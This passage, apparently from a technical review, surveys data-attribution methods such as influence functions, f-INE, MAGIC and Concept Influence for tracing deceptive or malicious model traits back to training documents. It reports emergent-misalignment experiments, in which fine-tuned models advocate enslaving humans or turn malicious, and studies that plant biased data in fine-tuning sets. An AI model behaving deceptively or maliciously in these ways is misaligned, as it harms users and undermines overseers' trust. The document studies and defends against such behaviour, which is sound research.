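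Mlodozeniec and colleagues try to avoid the retraining. They train several models on the full data and estimate how each one's output would change without the documents. They add these estimates to the actual outputs and compare the simulated outputs with the original ones. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the simulated outputs were closer than the original ones to those of models actually trained on less data. In a test with handwritten digits, they identified training images that they predicted would affect the variance of the outputs much more than their average, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

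They also derive influence functions without the usual assumption that training has a single best set of weights to reach. The derivation starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows a document's effect through every update of an actual training run. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles at a local minimum, the result converges to the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the training loss is flat. Shifting each trained model by its own influence function therefore gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the document would produce. On the concrete data, the results of unrolled differentiation and influence functions had a correlation of about 90% late in training.

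The theorem gives influence functions a clearer meaning for neural networks, but it doesn't guarantee accurate scores for large language models, whose training stops well short of a minimum.

The method could also miss changes like the one in the table. It makes a small adjustment to each finished model, and adjusting an ordinary run this way is unlikely to predict a 40-point jump in deception. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested it only on small networks, none of which were language models.

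### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues also object to relying on averages. Removing one document might raise a model's accuracy by 0.1 points in every training run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. The average effect is the same, but the first document matters more to someone who trains once, and the second to someone who trains many models and keeps the best.

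Their definition of influence is based on a guessing game. Someone sees the result of a training run and has to guess whether a set of documents, S, was in the training data. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influential S is. They measure this with

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where α is the chance of guessing that S was absent when it was present, β is the chance of the opposite mistake, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If μ is 0, the guesser can do no better than chance. If the articles raised deception by half a point and runs had a standard deviation of two points, μ would be 0.25. A guesser who allowed a 5% rate for the first mistake would then make the second one 92% of the time.

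Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm estimates it from the steps of a single run, with a second model for comparison:

1. Train the model on all the data, including S, and train an auxiliary model from different starting weights.
2. At regular checkpoints, take a random batch of other training examples and add S to it. Calculate how closely the gradients of this batch align with the gradient of a test question.
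3. Do the same for a random batch without S.
4. Subtract the auxiliary model's values from both sets of results, to remove trends that the two models share.
5. Try every threshold for telling the two sets apart. Convert each pair of error rates into a value of μ and keep the one furthest from zero.

Both sets of results come from models that trained on S. The algorithm therefore compares training steps with and without S, whereas the definition compares whole training runs. Panda and colleagues connect the two with a theorem about combining many similar steps, but the theorem gives only an upper limit on the total influence. Because the algorithm keeps the most extreme value of μ, irrelevant documents will also get nonzero scores by chance.

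The researchers tested f-INE on Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions and answers. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. Negative answers to test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, but there were only ten questions per topic. They then ranked all the training examples by influence on those questions. A random ranking would put 20% of the Biden examples in the top fifth. f-INE put more than 60% there, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities over training.

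One biased example was a short story about Biden's childhood that only hinted at cynicism and division. LESS did not rank it highly because its average gradient similarity was unremarkable, but its similarity was unusually high at some checkpoints, and f-INE placed it in the top 10%. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less on average than LESS's across three training runs. f-INE's better recovery of planted examples is stronger evidence for the method, since stable scores can still be wrong. However, the researchers did not check the Llama scores by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining.

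This test differs greatly from pretraining. The biased examples for each topic made up nearly 5% of the fine-tuning set, about 100,000 times the share that three hundred articles would have in a trillion-token corpus. They also named the subject of the test questions, whereas most deception questions would share no distinctive name with the articles. Even under these favorable conditions, someone inspecting the top fifth of the list would have read about 220 examples to find about 30 of the 50 about Biden.

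### The exact effect on one model

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, measures each document's influence on one particular model. It fixes every source of randomness in training and calculates how the model's score would change if that document counted slightly more or less.

The calculation starts with the gradient of the query at the finished model and goes backwards through training one update at a time. At each update, it computes how much each document in the batch affected the query through that update, and how a small change in the weights before that update would have affected the query. A document's score is the sum of its effects over the whole run.

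Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. Removing more data made the predictions less accurate, because the method assumes that effects grow in proportion to the amount removed.

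MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight changes these gradients only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't score the documents used in those steps.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic. For an 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, or by a factor of 50 to 150 every thousand steps, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the gradient's size fixed the overflow, but the correlation between the predictions and the retraining results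 was only about 0.2, which was indistinguishable from chance.

Attribution scores worked much better over shorter stretches of training. For a 152-million-parameter model, scores covering 100 steps had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the results of retraining. On the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when the stretch was extended to 400 steps, though that test also used smaller batches. These results fit the earlier finding that tiny changes to training build up over thousands of steps.

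The researchers could learn almost nothing about one run from accurate scores for another. When they scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings had correlations of at most 0.09. Broader patterns did recur, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that the contributions of whole domains of text were broadly consistent across seeds in models of 160 and 410 million parameters, apart from one failed run.

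Lee and colleagues' results also show why adding up MAGIC scores for the three hundred articles would be risky. The scores for worked examples averaged close to zero because helpful and harmful blocks largely cancelled out. Yet when the researchers removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random text. The removal lasted for eight passes through the data, far longer than the 100 steps that the scores covered. The examples may also have mattered partly because they shared the test's format.

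### What MAGIC costs and why it needs several seeds

Each query costs three to five times as much as training the model. For a model like those of Tice and colleagues, which cost about $40,000 each to train, one query would add $120,000 to $200,000. A single query can average over a whole deception test, as long as the test is scored using probabilities instead of by counting chosen answers. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents ways to estimate scores for many separate queries from fewer backward passes, tested on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. These methods still fix all the randomness, so they don't reduce the number of seeds needed.

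Wang (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, proposed an approximation that takes less compute. It too describes a single run, estimating what would have changed if a document had been missing from one particular training step, given the exact order of the data.

For that price, MAGIC scores every document in the corpus. A developer who already suspects the three hundred articles can spend less, about $40,000, by repeating the run once with the same seed but with placebos in place of the articles. This method doesn't depend on smooth training. But matched runs diverge after any change in the text, so another equally suitable set of placebos might give a different result.

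To draw conclusions about the recipe, the developer has to average MAGIC's predictions over seeds. If the predictions are accurate, they will vary from seed to seed as much as the real effects do. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a half-point shift takes 25 pairs of matched runs, which would cost $2 million at this model size. MAGIC would also need about 25 seeds, which would cost $4 million to $6 million in total. MAGIC is worth considering only if the developer also wants scores for other documents.

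### Bayesian influence functions

Bayesian methods treat the trained model as one of many plausible models and ask how the documents affect the whole collection. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, explore this collection by starting from the finished model and repeatedly nudging its weights at random. Other terms in each update keep the weights close to where they started and favour a good fit to the training data. At each step, the researchers record the loss on every document of interest and the value of the query. The influence of document z on query f is then

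−Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

where L(z, θ) is the loss on the document, θ stands for the changing weights and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If f is the loss on a deceptive answer and it tends to fall whenever the loss on an article falls, counting the article more heavily should make that answer more likely.

This avoids calculating the Hessian. On the largest models Kreer and colleagues tested, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. They describe it as a form of distributional attribution that predicts a shift in the average. But the weights stay close to one trained model, so the method doesn't cover the very different models that other seeds would produce.

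On an image classifier, the Bayesian method predicted retraining about as well as EK-FAC. Both methods' accuracy varied a lot between seeds, usually rising and falling together. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method's best average correlation with retraining, after a wide search over settings, was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for simple gradient similarity. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling weights for language models and expect better samplers to close the gap.

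They also tested both methods on Pythia-2.8B with a query that resembles a disposition, in which an assistant describes its objective as helping people. They scored 400 training sequences and read the top three from each method. They report that both methods "perform poorly on Pythia-2.8B". The Bayesian method's top sequences mostly shared common words with the query, such as "to" and "my". The researchers did not retrain the model, and the 400 sequences may have contained nothing relevant, so the test is weak evidence that the methods fail. But it gives developers no reason to rely on them for tracing deception.

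### Choosing a method for three hundred articles

The best method depends on whether the developer already suspects the articles and whether the question concerns one model or the recipe.

| Question | Most suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the articles change the average deception score? | Matched runs over many seeds | Takes dozens of runs or more |
| Do they make a badly deceptive model more likely? | Many runs, comparing the whole distribution | May take hundreds of runs |
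| How would this model have turned out without them? | One repeat run with the same seed and placebos | Applies to one seed and one set of placebos |
| Which documents affected this model during a short stretch of training? | MAGIC, checked by retraining | Unreliable over long runs |
| Which fine-tuning examples should someone inspect first? | f-INE | Ranks many harmless examples highly |

None of these studies tested its method on a few hundred documents in a full pretraining run, or on a general disposition such as deception. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing a full pretraining run, because they trained their models from scratch and checked the scores by retraining. A developer could imitate their successful tests by placing all three hundred articles within 100 steps of midtraining and applying MAGIC to those steps. The scores would show how the articles had affected one model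 by the end of those steps, but not whether the effect would last through the rest of training or appear under another seed.

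## Tracing a trait instead of a single answer to its documents

Every attribution method traces a query back to the training data. The query is easy to choose for a fact, because only one completion is right, but a trait has no single correct output. A model can deceive by hiding a mistake, inventing a source or misleading its evaluators, and it can do each of these in many ways. A developer who wants to know whether the three hundred articles made a model more deceptive has to choose something to represent all these forms of deception.

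### Why one answer makes a poor query

The simplest query is the loss on one deceptive answer, but that loss depends on every word of the answer. If a model falsely reports that it has backed up a database, most of the words in its answer are about databases, so a manual on backups may score higher than an article about deception.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model partly on bigoted and conspiratorial opinions, then asked it how to take revenge on someone. Its violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Standard influence scores traced the answer largely to training examples about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

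Larger models may be less prone to this. According to Kreer and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that shared tokens best predicted high influence in small models, while larger models showed more abstract similarities.

The format of an answer can affect its gradient more than its content does. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data. They measured how closely the gradients of the resulting datasets aligned, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Datasets that shared a format but not a subject scored about 0.4 after a correction for noise. Datasets with the same questions in different kinds of format scored about 0. These were fine-tuning examples with short answers,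 so the result may not hold for whole pretraining documents. If it does, a query written as a chat reply would match other chats more closely than articles, whatever the articles said about deception.

Comparing two answers removes some of these accidental matches. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, subtracted the influence on an incorrect sentence from the influence on a correct one. A developer could likewise subtract a document's influence on an honest answer from its influence on a deceptive answer to the same question. However, the two answers would still differ in more than honesty, since the honest one might apologise or explain an error.

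### Topic and stance

A method can find documents on the right topic without finding the ones that changed the model's position. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits in which volunteers added sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then used MAGIC to score each passage's influence. For queries about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the edits, with each of five random seeds. For other queries about the same companies and politicians, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, about as many as expected by chance.

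This shows that the scores respond to the topic. It is weaker evidence about values, because several of the sample queries just add the words "animal welfare" to a name, and a keyword search might have found the same passages. The researchers also measured how well the model predicted text, which they acknowledge is different from measuring what a chatbot would say in conversation.

Brazilek and Dunn later tried MAGIC on their matched passages, which differ in a single feature of style. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the measured effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They also tested how well fine-tuned models predicted text about animal welfare. Moral language and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but these nearly vanished once both versions of each passage used the same vocabulary, because the models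 had mostly learned the words. The three hundred articles and their placebos would be similarly hard, because they share a topic and differ only in whether the AI deceives anyone.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already affected the largest commercial models, and that dilution weakens the effect by a factor of only two to five. But the edits made up half of the passages in their fine-tuning set. In a corpus of a billion documents, 118 passages would be about four million times rarer. Even if developers gave Wikipedia nine times its natural weight, as the researchers assume in their example, the passages would still be nearly half a million times rarer than in the fine-tuning set.

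### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Most tests of trait attribution use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and it began to advocate enslaving humans. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice can have a similar effect.

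This misbehaviour suits attribution research because it is broad, like a disposition, but also large. The researchers know which examples they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning also takes little compute, so they can remove the examples a method ranks highest, retrain the model and check whether it behaves better.

### Replacing the answer with an internal direction

Kowal and colleagues change the query to avoid the influence of an answer's incidental wording. As a model reads or writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Traits such as malice or flattery correspond roughly to directions in these activations. To find a direction, researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the result to the activations while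 the model writes usually makes the trait stronger.

Let a(x, θ) be the activations at one layer when a model with weights θ processes text x, and let v be the direction for the trait. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v·a, which is high when the trait is active. Concept Influence uses this number in place of the loss on an answer:

score(z) = −∇(v·a(x, θ))ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

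Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the Hessian H and the document's gradient g(z) are the same as in a standard influence score. The minus sign makes the score positive if counting document z more heavily would strengthen the trait. The method still needs some text x, and the researchers used the fine-tuned model's worst answers. The direction determines which aspect of those answers affects the score.

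Kowal and colleagues show that two methods that take less compute are rough approximations of this one. Projection difference measures how much further the training answer lies along v than the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. The vector filter measures only how far the training answer lies along v. Suppose a training answer scores 4 for malice and the model's own answer would have scored 3.8. The vector filter gives the example a high score of 4, but projection difference gives it only 0.2, because the model has little left to learn from it.

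| Method | What it uses | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence | Loss on an answer, gradients and the Hessian | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Trait direction, gradients and the Hessian | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Trait direction and two sets of activations | 142 |
| Vector filter | Trait direction and one set of activations | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods don't include estimating the Hessian. At $2 an hour for one processor, scoring a billion examples of the same length would cost about $650,000 with Concept Influence and $32,000 with the vector filter.

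The researchers tested the methods on a Qwen and a Llama model with seven to eight billion parameters each. They used four datasets (biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers to mathematics problems), each half harmless and half harmful. Another model scored the fine-tuned models for malice and sycophancy from 0 to 100. The researchers then retrained the models without the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples.

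Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset scored about 1 for malice, and the model trained on the top-ranked examples scored about ten times as high. Part of that rise comes from leaving out the harmless half of the data. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples more cleanly than standard influence scores did, for both traits and on all four datasets.

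Those two methods use the same Hessian and document gradients and differ only in the query. Changing the query was enough to reorder much of the list, since the two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

The methods that need less compute did well when the harmful examples resembled the test. Projection difference even did best on two datasets for sycophancy in the Qwen model. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the wrong mathematics answers. Training on these answers can make a model malicious, even though they don't sound malicious. A search for text that looks deceptive could likewise miss harmful documents that don't look deceptive.

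The vector filter did best in a more realistic test, which used conversations volunteers wrote to train assistants. Fine-tuning a Qwen base model on all of them raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. The lower malice score may be partly due to training on less data, because malice rose with the amount of data.

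To apply these methods to pretraining, a developer needs a trait direction in the base model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such directions in 17 checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave each checkpoint descriptions of a character, such as a man who intends to cause harm, and had it continue the story. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still strengthen the same traits in the finished assistant. The direction for malice formed much earlier than the one for humour.

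If three hundred articles were spread evenly through pretraining, on average fewer than one would come before that 0.22% mark, so the articles could hardly have created a direction that forms so early. They could have refined it or made the model use it more often, which is a smaller change and probably harder to trace.

### Which bad advice does the damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, kept the model's answers as the query but combined many of them. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice about cars and education. They then collected ten answers to each of 44 unrelated questions, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). The gradient of the query was

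Σ (sᵢ − s̄) gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of one answer, sᵢ is its score and s̄ is the average score for the same question. Features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel out. Using half the questions produced similar rankings, and queries built from one type of question also worked for the others. The scores therefore captured something broader than the wording of particular answers.

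To check the rankings, the researchers removed 20% of the examples and retrained with 12 different seeds for each choice. They compared influence scores with WildGuard, an existing classifier that judges whether text is harmful. These are the results for career advice:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence | About 40% |
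| The 20% with the lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

Removing low-influence examples made the model worse, apparently because they had been diluting the effect of the others. But training on the low-influence examples alone still produced a misaligned model.

Even in a small training set, the choice of examples could greatly affect misalignment. Training on one selection of 5% of the examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another gave only 20%. Each selection had 295 of the 5,900 examples, almost exactly the number of deception articles. But the model was fine-tuned only on its selection, after all its other training.

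The most influential examples also differed between models. Rankings from the Olmo, Qwen and Llama families mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, but some correlations for careers and education were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering worked best with scores from the model that the researchers were retraining, and scores from other models recovered only part of the effect. A developer who scores the three hundred articles with a small open model can't assume that the ranking holds for a larger one.

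Paulo and colleagues looked for what the most influential examples had in common. One of these was advice to a would-be digital marketer to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential was advice to a software engineer with 14 years of experience to take a beginners' course. A judge model rated every example for wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the model less than selecting them by influence did. The researchers found no convincing explanation for what made examples influential, so a developer could not use their results to write a simple content filter.

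### From persona features to web pages

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace misalignment back to the kind of pretraining text that made it possible. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as sarcasm. Their method had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on harmful medical, legal or computer security advice, and made a second version of each with good advice from the same field.
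2. They compared the two versions on 44 prompts to find the features that harmful advice had made more active, then selected 25 to 39 relevant ones per model by hand.
3. They strengthened each selected feature in a well-behaved model to see whether it caused misalignment. About a fifth did. The strongest, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Random features had almost no effect.
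4. They ranked one million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of the features that had caused misalignment.

The top documents often described villains, including characters on fan sites, or dealt with domination and coercive control. Some were first-person accounts of abuse, and others reported on vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence. Features for sarcasm responded to an ironic tone in documents on many subjects. One feature responded to text about artificial intelligence and dystopian futures, but strengthening it made only 4.4% of answers misaligned, the lowest rate among the nine such features in that model. If these features also underlie deception, much of the relevant pretraining text may be unrelated to AI.

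The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top documents for one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written documents did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned up the best candidates and turned them into answers to prompts. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers also had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with few incoherent ones. In the model that reached 10.4%, training on questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0%. The content therefore mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the effects of those two.

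The four models' training data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a sample of the Olmo 3 corpus as a substitute and don't know whether any of the models had trained on the documents they found. The link between documents and features is a correlation, because a page about a villain can activate a feature that the model learned from other text. A direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining or midtraining, but they lacked the resources to run one. The search alone took up to eight days for the largest model, and at that speed a billion documents would take about 22 years on the same equipment.

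### Finding three hundred documents among a billion

Harmful examples made up half of Kowal and colleagues' datasets and all of the career advice that Paulo and colleagues ranked. Finding three hundred articles in a trillion tokens is far harder. At 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus would contain a billion documents, and the articles would make up only one in 3.3 million of them.

Suppose a method flags a share r of the articles and a share α of all other documents. In a corpus of N documents, the share of flagged documents that really are the articles is about

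300r / (300r + αN)

With r = 90%, the method finds 270 of the articles. The table shows how many other documents it flags along with them.

| False-positive rate | Other documents flagged | Articles among flagged documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 37,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 in 38 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 1 in 5 |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent in most settings, here means reading a million documents to find 270. At a minute each, that would take one person about eight years.

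Existing scores are much less accurate than this. Paulo and colleagues also mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and measured how often a randomly chosen bad example outranked a randomly chosen good one. It did so 91.7% of the time with EK-FAC influence scores and 99.98% with WildGuard. At those rates, in a corpus of a billion documents, an average of 83 million unrelated documents would outrank each article under EK-FAC, and 200,000 would under WildGuard. In the same experiment, however, filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, so a score that is better at recognising bad text is not necessarily better at finding the text that changes a model.

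A developer could run a second method on the million flagged documents. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 243 articles and about 1,000 other documents. In practice, the two methods would make some of the same mistakes. For example, a novel about a con artist would probably activate a deception feature and also look deceptive to a classifier.

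If a model's readiness to deceive comes from millions of texts, many of the extra documents flagged may have influenced it as much as any of the three hundred articles did. They count as false positives only because the developer is asking about those particular articles.

The problem largely disappears if the developer already suspects the articles. They can then compare the articles' scores with those of three hundred placebos and detect an average difference as small as about a quarter of a standard deviation. But articles about deception tend to activate a deception direction because of what they describe, whether or not training on them changed the model's behavior.

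### Testing the candidates

A high score therefore only marks a document as a candidate, and the developer has to test it by changing the training data. Vetter and colleagues found that documents that reliably strengthened a feature still did not produce the behaviour associated with it.

Removing documents from a corpus tests whether the model would have behaved differently without them, with the rest of the corpus unchanged. Removal may show no change if similar texts that remain have the same effect. Inserting documents tests whether they can shift behaviour when added to a particular corpus. If that corpus contains few similar texts, insertion can find an effect that removal misses.

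With a million flagged documents, a sensible first step is to remove them all at once and compare the effect with that of removing random documents, as Dai and colleagues did for grammar. The flagged documents make up 0.1% of the corpus, so their combined effect could be large enough to detect in a few runs. If the deception score falls, the developer can divide the documents into groups, such as crime fiction, political blogs and news about AI, and remove one group at a time. The new models should use different seeds from the model used to compute the scores, because some documents will have ranked highly only because of randomness in that run.

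Each division makes the expected effect smaller, so the next test needs more runs. Once the developer has narrowed the search to three hundred articles, they need the same insertion experiment they would have needed if they had started with those articles.
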